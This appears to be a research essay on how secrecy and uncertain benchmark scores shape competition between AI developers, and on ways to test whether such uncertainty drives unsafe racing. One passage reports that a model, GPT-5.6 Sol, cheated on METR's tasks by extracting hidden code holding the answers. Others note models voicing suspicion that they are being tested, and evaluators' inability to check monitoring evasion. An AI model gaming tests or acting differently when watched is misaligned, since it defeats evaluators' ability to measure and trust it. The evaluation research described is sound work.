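Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. A table by Epoch AI shows that the highest score on record rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, an average of 1.25 points a month.

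Suppose that unreleased models improve at the same rate. Three months of unreleased progress is then worth 3.75 points, nearly twice the gap between the two companies. If both have three months of it, OpenAI is still 2 points ahead. If only Anthropic does, Anthropic leads by 1.75 points, and if only OpenAI does, OpenAI leads by 5.75. In general, OpenAI's true lead is

2 + 1.25 × (*m*<sub>O</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>),

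where *m*<sub>O</sub> and *m*<sub>A</sub> are the months of unreleased progress at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is ahead if it has at least seven weeks more than OpenAI, so public scores cannot settle which company has the better model. This error isn't random noise of the kind that merely weakens a proxy, because a company's public score is furthest below its true strength when it is hiding the most.

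The scores of released models are uncertain too. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The width of that interval is equivalent to about five months of progress, and the interval includes 162.5, the score with which Claude Fable 5 broke GPT-5.5 Pro's record.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If software matters most for speeding up AI research, the company with the lower overall score may have been in the stronger position. Even the best scores may not mean that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two that led the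 index, met the standard expected of an employee.

Another index shows how much a model's score depends on the choice of tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index. Soon after Astra's launch, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed that Astra performed about as well on this index as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the index and placed Astra 6 points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

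### Models that rivals could not test in 2026

Companies held back models in 2026 or let only a few outsiders use them. Selected partners had access to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 for some time before its release in November, according to *Anthropic шокираше*, an article on the Macedonian news site Denar.mk. On the day of the release, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of an important conjecture about quantum computing. The startup had used an unreleased Anthropic model, and Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that it was Fable 5.2. Rivals could not tell from the announcement whether Anthropic had a model stronger than Fable 5.2.

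Developers announce other models but restrict who can use them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that only security customers vetted by OpenAI can use GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser during tests. Rivals know that figure but cannot try the model on tasks they choose. Anthropic similarly offers Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but fewer safeguards, to approved organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. If Fable 5.2 refuses a task, a rival learns about its safeguards but not whether the underlying model can do the task.

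A company can also compare its secret models with its rivals' public ones, a comparison its rivals cannot make. The online profile *Epoch AI* describes how Anthropic adapted Epoch's index for internal use. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Such comparisons give a company private information about capability, in almost exactly the sense that bargaining theorists use the term.

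Internal research speed matters even more for the future. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in autumn 2026 that internal models had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Denar.mk, which relayed the finding, said many uncertainties remained. If a developer's progress doubled from 1.25 to 2.5 points a month, three months of unreleased progress would amount to 7.5 points instead of 3.75. The 7.5-point estimate is probably too high, because developers also used AI to build the models they have already released, and the public trend therefore includes some of the speed-up.

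### When developers are unsure of their own strength

A general may not know how well his army would fight, but he can at least count his soldiers. AI developers may disagree with their own testers about what a model has already done. METR usually measures a model by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

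| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR considered none of these estimates robust, and which one is used also affects how Sol compares with rival models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

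METR was less uncertain than the table makes it look. OpenAI had also shared other benchmark scores, and METR believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on those scores and the long-term trend in AI. OpenAI presumably knew more than METR, but it could not remove the uncertainty just by repeating the test, because someone still had to decide what counted as success.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, gives clearer evidence that a developer can be surprised by its own model. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was "puzzled" when Sol scored only 7.8 percent. The cause was partly the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually discarded its oldest moves as well.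 When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it also had good reason to doubt the low one, since Sol had solved hard mathematical problems and finished other games.

GPT-6 Astra later showed an even larger difference. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with a standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's memory features. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when set to do no extended reasoning. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark and the report, treats the 62.7 percent score as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same harness. The 99.9 percent score is closer to what OpenAI can do with the model, since OpenAI uses similar settings in its own products.

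Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly mislead a rival. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models were tested with different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8 percent.

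Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic, as quoted by Denar.mk, acknowledged that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voice this suspicion more often than its other recent models, which makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Even a developer with complete access to a model may therefore be unsure how it will behave once deployed.

Researchers can't measure a developer's private information from outsiders' uncertainty alone, because the developer may share some of that uncertainty. Suppose that outsiders' estimates of a model's score have a standard deviation of 3 points and the developer's own estimate has one of 1 point. The variances are 9 and 1, so the developer's private information accounts for 8/9, or 89 percent, of the outsiders' uncertainty. If the developer's standard deviation were 2.5 points (a variance of 6.25), the share would fall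 to 31 percent, although outsiders would be just as uncertain. This calculation assumes that the developer knows everything the outsiders know and that neither is overconfident.

Developers can learn more by running more tests, much as B could spend resources to learn its strength in Gibilisco and colleagues' model. A researcher would therefore need to know which models a company had built and which tests it had run by a given date.

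### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Several organizations have tried to measure the gap between American and Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). By DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it matched models that were only about two months old.

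CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, so it might also have had reasons to prefer one answer. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, included some whose tasks were not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, and a developer can look stronger this way without lying, so DeepSeek's estimate is probably the less reliable of the two.

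CAISI combined its results using item response theory, a method designed for exams. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

Because this formula allows for difficulty, the method avoids a problem with raw percentages. Suppose one model has ten times the odds of solving any given task that another has. On an easy task that the better model solves 99 percent of the time, the other will succeed 91 percent of the time. On a harder task, the figures might be 80 and 29 percent. The difference in capability is the same, but the gap in scores grows from 8 to 51 points. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American model at the time show a similar pattern:

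| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% |

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI models can differ widely. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 percent in October 2026. That estimate compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, with the best Anthropic model, which scored 83.4. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. New models had come out in between, but the choice of test probably explains much of the difference. Neither comparison shows how many months it would take to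 close the gap.

Other estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with the best closed models on cyberattack tasks. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, but in a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in that attack than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier, so its lag there was longer than the 4-to-7-month range suggests.

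UK AISI warned against applying its results to skills other than cyberattacks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Because the comparison was between open and closed models, it did not measure China's best closed models, which may have been stronger.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared soon afterwards. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing abilities that ordinary customers could not see. But their overall estimate for Kimi K3 relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which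 tests they could run.

More recent estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a September estimate by Mozilla that put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier. It also forecast that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

All these estimates date a model from its release, so they share the weakness of the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released eight months earlier. If the American developer finished its model three months before releasing it and the Chinese developer only one month before, the real gap is 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 months. If the Chinese developer waited longer than the American one, the real gap is less than eight months. Measuring released models more precisely would not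 solve this.

### What governments know and what they worry about

Governments and companies have different information. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). CAISI has no such access to Chinese models. An American official who compared unreleased American models with released Chinese ones would overestimate the American lead. CAISI's published comparison avoids this error by using only released models from both countries, but officials may still base their private beliefs on everything they have seen.

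Governments also pay attention to more than models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. None had a clear answer. The question matters because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

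Qian found that people continued to think China was catching up, citing its engineers, data and electricity, even though it consistently trailed in evaluations. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of what China consumes, and Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. Treating electricity as a measure of AI capability repeats the mistake of treating CINC as a measure of military skill. Chinese-born researchers are also less likely to return to China than individual stories suggest. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

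Qian's account of what people in Washington believe is based on conversations during one trip, so it is weaker evidence than a survey or internal documents would be. Qian attributes much of the concern to anxiety, but some of it could also be a reasonable response to uncertainty, because no benchmark can rule out an unreleased Chinese model. Measuring American beliefs only by the gap in scores would miss both explanations.

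### Evaluators with access to unreleased models

Outside evaluators come closest to seeing what AI developers can't see about their rivals' models. UK AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design all tested Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times. An evaluator that gave the same tasks to several companies' unreleased models could in principle tell which company was ahead, which none of the companies could do alone.

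Confidentiality limits how much of this knowledge others can use. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR cautioned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. If companies used that right, the published evaluations would be a selected sample, possibly missing the most revealing ones.

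Testing a model shortly before release also misses much of what happens inside the company. METR said such testing could not show whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because checking that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Nor can it measure research speed, which depends on how staff use models every day. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is valuable because it concerns research speed inside the company. Once METR published the estimate, Anthropic's rivals knew it too, so a researcher would have to record both when METR learned something and when it published it.

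## Testing whether uncertainty about rivals drives an AI race

AI developers don't go to war with each other, so researchers need a different outcome to explain. The usual fear is that a developer worried about losing will spend less on safety work or release a model before it has been fully tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, claims that developers often cut safety evaluations short when a competitor announces a breakthrough. Even if this is true, those developers are reacting to what a rival has revealed rather than to what it might be hiding. In theoretical models, whether secrecy makes such a race more dangerous depends on how evenly matched the rivals are and how much luck is involved.

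### A model of a dangerous race

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states that are competing to build a powerful but dangerous technology. The model works equally well for two AI developers:

- Each developer has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*.
- It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*.
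- Developer 1 wins with probability exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)], where *m* is the decisiveness of the race.
- The winner uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both developers equally.
- Winning with a technology that works is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins and its technology works, the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is the enmity between the two.

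Decisiveness, *m*, determines how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A developer whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

The model has three information conditions. With no information, neither developer knows even its own capability. With private information, each knows only its own, and with public information, each knows both. Private information never makes the race safer than no information. Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the main example, where *μ* is 1.44 and *η* is 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once *m* passes about 6.

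Public information has two opposite effects. If developers learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain from taking risks and the stronger one can afford to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both have a strong reason to cut safety. Suppose they know that they are exactly equal and both choose safety *s*. By cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*, a developer raises its chance of winning by *mε*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *ηs* to it, so it gains *mεηs*/4. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins is now less safe by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/2. The gain and the loss balance when

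*s* = 2 / (*mη*).

When *η* is 0.9, equal developers choose a safety level of 0.74 if *m* is 3, 0.37 if *m* is 6, and 0.11 if *m* is 20. Equal developers therefore choose more safety when luck matters more, because cutting safety gains them less. With private information, neither developer knows whether the race is close, so a weak one may take risks against a rival it could never have caught, and a strong one may stay careful when a rival is just behind it.

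### When the better performer always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) were more pessimistic about openness. Using an earlier model, they concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In their model, the team with the highest performance always wins, which is the same as making *m* infinitely large in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. This gives simple formulas for the safety levels.

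If capabilities are private information and each developer's safety is a fixed fraction *a* of its capability, a developer with capability *x* wins when its rival's capability is lower, which has probability *x*/*μ*. If it cuts its safety by *ε*, it also beats a rival whose capability is up to *ε*/(1 − *a*) higher than its own. Each of these extra wins is worth *η* times the developer's safety level, or *ηax*. The expected gain is therefore *εηax* / [(1 − *a*)*μ*], and the expected loss from making its other wins less safe is *εx*/*μ*. These are equal when *a* = 1/(1 + *η*), so the developer chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*), or 1 if that exceeds 1.

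With public information, only the gap between the two developers' capabilities matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other developer can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − gap. Winning would give the other developer at most *s* − gap, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *η*)*s*, so it stays behind if *s* is at most gap/*η*. The leader therefore chooses gap/*η*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *η*.

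Two pairs of developers show how differently these rules work when *η* is 0.9:

| Capabilities | Risk of disaster with private information | Risk of disaster with public information |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.9 | 0% | 89% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 21% | 0% |

The average risk over all possible pairs depends on *μ*, which determines how much capability matters compared with cutting safety:

| *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
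|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When *μ* is 3, a race with private information is dangerous only if both capabilities are below 1.9, which happens in 40 percent of races. If information is public, the race is dangerous whenever the gap between capabilities is below 0.9. This happens in 51 percent of races, and the average risk in those races is also higher. When *μ* is 1, neither developer is ever capable enough to feel safe without knowing its rival's capability, and openness helps slightly. Armstrong and colleagues noticed similar exceptions when enmity was low.

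With *η* at 0.9, the two risks are equal when *μ* is about 1.44, which is also the value of *μ* in the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper. The extra danger from openness in that example therefore almost disappears when *m* is infinite, although it exists at values of *m* above 6. The online-first copy of the paper gives a condition, *μ* > [(1 + *η*)³ + *η*²] / (3*η*), that would put the point of equal risk at 2.84. The formulas above give a square instead of the cube, and even the corrected condition holds only when *μ* is at least 1 + *η*, so the 1.44 here comes from comparing the two risks directly.

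More competitors increase the risk of disaster in most cases. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with *μ* at 3 and *η* at 0.9, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 13 to 46 percent with private information and from 27 to 51 percent with public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. That seems likely to be true of AI, since companies that are behind also release models.

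It is hard to say which condition AI developers are in. Their information is partly public and partly private, because they can test each other's released models but not the unreleased ones. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to having no information, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Decisiveness is just as uncertain. If progress comes from using more computing power in known ways, a developer with more chips has a predictable advantage and *m* is high. If it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, *m* is low. A finding that secrecy made developers more careful in one period therefore might not hold in the next.

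### Historical races as illustrations

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, arranged by how large the gap with a capable leader was and whether the information was public:

| Case | Information | Gap | Risk taken by the state that was behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet missile race | Private | Large | High |
| Space race after Sputnik | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |
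| States in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

The cases match the model's predictions, but they don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination and the people who built the model chose them. They also don't measure the model's outcome, which is how much safety a state gives up to go faster. For the missile race, the evidence is the number of missiles the United States built. Most members of the treaty were not racing. The space race sped up after Sputnik, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later, but Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that it was probably less dangerous overall than other technology races.

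Other explanations are also possible. The United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead. South Africa, with six nuclear weapons, was not close behind either superpower, and it had reason to work slowly and secretly because discovery could have led to sanctions or an attack. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for inspections and assures each member that others will also hold back, so it may have prevented races by easing a commitment problem.

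The atomic bomb is a better case for studying decisiveness because it allows a comparison within a single race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the project reached 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. In 1945 the government tested the first bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and his colleagues had shown only that this was very unlikely.

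This fits the prediction that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. However, the United States entered the war in December 1941, so enmity increased at about the same time. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, so uncertainty about Germany mattered to some of those involved. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war, and fear of a German bomb cannot explain those risks.

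### Too few developers for statistics

With AI, researchers could try to repeat the statistical approach used for states. Suppose they record every quarter whether each developer released a model without finishing its planned safety tests. They want to know whether this happens more often when developers know little about their rivals. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, they would need about

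(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

independent observations in each group, or nearly 400 in total. Six developers observed every quarter for five years provide 6 × 4 × 5 = 120. If these divide evenly into groups of 60, the researchers could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 10 to 30 percent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight developers that were at or near the frontier between 2023 and 2026, but even eight would provide only 160 observations in five years.

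The observations are not independent either, because a careless company will probably be careless again next quarter. If the correlation between any two of a developer's 20 quarters is only 0.1, the 120 observations contain as much information as about 41 independent ones, since 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 41. Developers also react to the same news at the same time, which reduces the effective number further.

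A developer may release a model early because it overestimates a rival's secret model, because it wants to win customers before a rival whose capabilities it knows, or because a commitment problem keeps the companies from slowing down together. All three would appear in the data as an early release, so collecting more data on the same companies would not separate them.

### Surprise releases

A more promising approach is to study how developers behave when they suddenly learn something about a rival. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's model changed a developer's plans.

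It is less clear which plans changed. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI's o3-mini model was finished and would be released in a couple of weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January. A researcher who compared only release dates would have counted this as a reaction to R1. A company can also bring a release forward without cutting safety work, since it may have finished testing early or been waiting for some other reason.

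Economists already study model releases as events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* uses 29 releases by leading developers to study share prices, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses 47 releases to study what markets expect. Prices are available every day, so economists can see a reaction within hours. To study safety in the same way, researchers would need records, made before a rival's surprise release, of when a developer planned to start testing, gave outside testers access and intended to release its model.

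Even with these dates, the response to R1 would be difficult to interpret. R1 was cheap to use and anyone could download it, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to respond that were unrelated to uncertainty. R1 may also have convinced American developers that slowing down was pointless because DeepSeek would continue, which is a commitment problem. The release also reduced uncertainty about DeepSeek, so if developers cut safety afterwards, the cause would be the discovery of a close rival, as in the public information condition, rather than continued ignorance.

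Models announced long before their release could help separate the effect of information about a rival's capabilities from the effect of commercial pressure. OpenAI published scores for its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so rivals learned how strong it was four months before they had to compete with it for customers. If rivals are reacting to the information itself, their testing schedules should change soon after December. If they are mainly worried about losing customers, more of the change should come near the release, although a company that plans ahead may respond to that threat early.

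### Documents disclosed in court

Lawsuits sometimes reveal what developers thought of each other in private. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which he co-founded, brought out an email that Sam Altman sent him in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is evidence of rivalry but not of private information. Altman did not want Google to control the technology, and that would have been true even if he had known exactly how far Google had got.

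An email Musk wrote in December 2018 is closer to what a test needs. He put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind at zero unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. Even government archives rarely contain a numerical estimate of relative strength written before the outcome was known. But the forecast is hard to score because it assumed no dramatic change in resources, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the following year. Musk also had a reason to understate OpenAI's chances, since a low estimate supported his earlier proposal to merge it with Tesla, his car company.

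Researchers using such documents should look for changes in safety plans that follow changes in beliefs about a rival. Suppose a company's managers cut a test from eight weeks to four after concluding that a rival was about to release a stronger model, and the rival turned out to have nothing ready. Private information would then be a plausible cause. If the emails discussed only revenue targets, commercial pressure would be more likely. If managers wrote that they would gladly wait if the others did, the problem would be that the companies could not commit to waiting. But lawyers choose which documents to present with the aim of winning a case, so the number of emails of each kind is weak evidence of how common each motive is.

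### Experiments with people and language models

Because there are few companies to study, experimenters can recruit people to play the part of developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people in a two-player race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a prize of 100. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

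The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high for a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. These associations may not be causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

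Players could see their rival's progress, past choices and accumulated risk throughout, so uncertainty about the rival's position cannot explain why they chose unsafe development so often, and the race itself was enough to produce those choices. This agrees with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study in which the rivals' hostility and the trailing state's capability can affect whether states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It also fits Quek's finding that private information added little when players already faced a commitment problem.

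Two small changes would turn this experiment into a test of Emery-Xu and colleagues' main prediction. First, the experimenters could hide the rival's progress from a randomly chosen half of the pairs. Second, they could make the result depend partly on luck for half of the pairs in each group, since in the original game the player in front always wins (maximum decisiveness). If the prediction is right, players who can see their rival's progress should be more careful, relative to those who can't, when luck matters more.

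With four groups and a yes-or-no outcome for each pair, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference would take about 200 pairs per group, or 1,600 people. That is nearly five times as many as in the original experiment, but still feasible online. To check whether commitment problems matter more, the experimenters could also let some pairs sign a binding agreement to develop safely. If hiding the rival's progress made no difference among pairs who could sign, but a large difference among the rest, uncertainty and commitment problems would be driving the race together.

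Ordinary participants may still behave differently from managers with careers and investors to think about, so running the same exercise with AI company staff would be more convincing. Researchers could give staff a fictional release decision and randomly vary what they know about a rival, how many customers they stand to lose, and whether the rival has made a binding promise to wait. A few hundred participants might be enough to compare the effects of these three factors, although people may claim to be more careful in an exercise than they would be at work.

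Language models are cheaper than people but are not yet good substitutes. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) checked whether models understood the same race, then had them play it with two to five players. The models could often recall the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate their expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change their later choices, even though the rules were the same. If a model became less careful when its rival's progress was hidden, researchers would therefore have to rule out that the new instructions had confused it.

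### Policies that mention competitors

Developers have also written down how they might respond to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It also reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

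OpenAI's condition depends on something a rival has visibly done, while Anthropic's depends on the size of its lead, which it cannot know without estimating what its rivals have not released. If Anthropic ever continued development because it judged its lead too small, researchers could ask it to record its estimate of the lead and compare the estimate with the models that rivals released over the following year. If Anthropic had badly underestimated its lead, private information would have contributed to the decision.

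The wording alone is not evidence that uncertainty makes developers less careful. Both conditions would make sense for a company that knew everything about its rivals but could not make them slow down. A company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue could also use either as an excuse. If a developer relaxed its safeguards only in products that were losing customers, that would suggest it was responding to commercial pressure.

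### Secrecy and agreements to slow down

Secrecy could also matter if developers try to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high, even without a binding agreement. At intermediate levels of risk, the same conditions can lead to either outcome, so a statistical study of firms in that range could find no visible reason why some raced and others did not.

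Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its models, and find that this makes holding back harder to sustain. Suppose the firms have agreed to develop at 40 percent of full speed. If one secretly goes at full speed and its rival finds out after three months, it has gained a lead of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 months of full-speed work. If the rival takes six months to find out, the lead grows to 3.6 months, which makes cheating more tempting.

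In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information can be harmful because rivals learn from it that they are close. When rivals have an agreement, information helps because each can check whether the other is keeping it. Hidden progress is then one cause of the commitment problem, so a researcher could not treat the two as competing explanations of a race.

One test would compare developers before and after they begin reporting their internal capabilities to outsiders. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, developers should be more willing to slow down once rivals can verify their progress sooner. The comparison would be more convincing if companies started reporting at different times for reasons unrelated to their willingness to slow down, such as new laws taking effect in different places. Otherwise, a company that is already comfortably profitable may be readier both to report and to slow down,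 which would make it look as though reporting had caused the slowdown.

### Recording beliefs before the answers are known

Many of these tests lack a record of what developers believed when they made their decisions. An outside evaluator trusted by several companies could collect one. Every three months, it could ask senior staff at each company to estimate how strong their rivals' best unreleased models are, with a range they are 90 percent sure of. It could also ask how many weeks of safety testing they plan for their own next model. The evaluator would keep the answers sealed, partly because competition law may forbid companies from sharing such plans, and compare the estimates with the rivals' models once those were released.

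Suppose a company believes that a rival's secret model scores 170 on some index, and cuts its planned testing from eight weeks to five. The rival then releases the model, and it scores only 164. If fear of a stronger rival caused the cut, the company should restore some of the testing time for its next model. If it keeps the shorter schedule, commercial pressure or a commitment problem is a better explanation. A handful of such episodes would be too few to estimate precisely how much private information matters, but they would show whether developers change their safety plans after learning that they had misjudged a rival.
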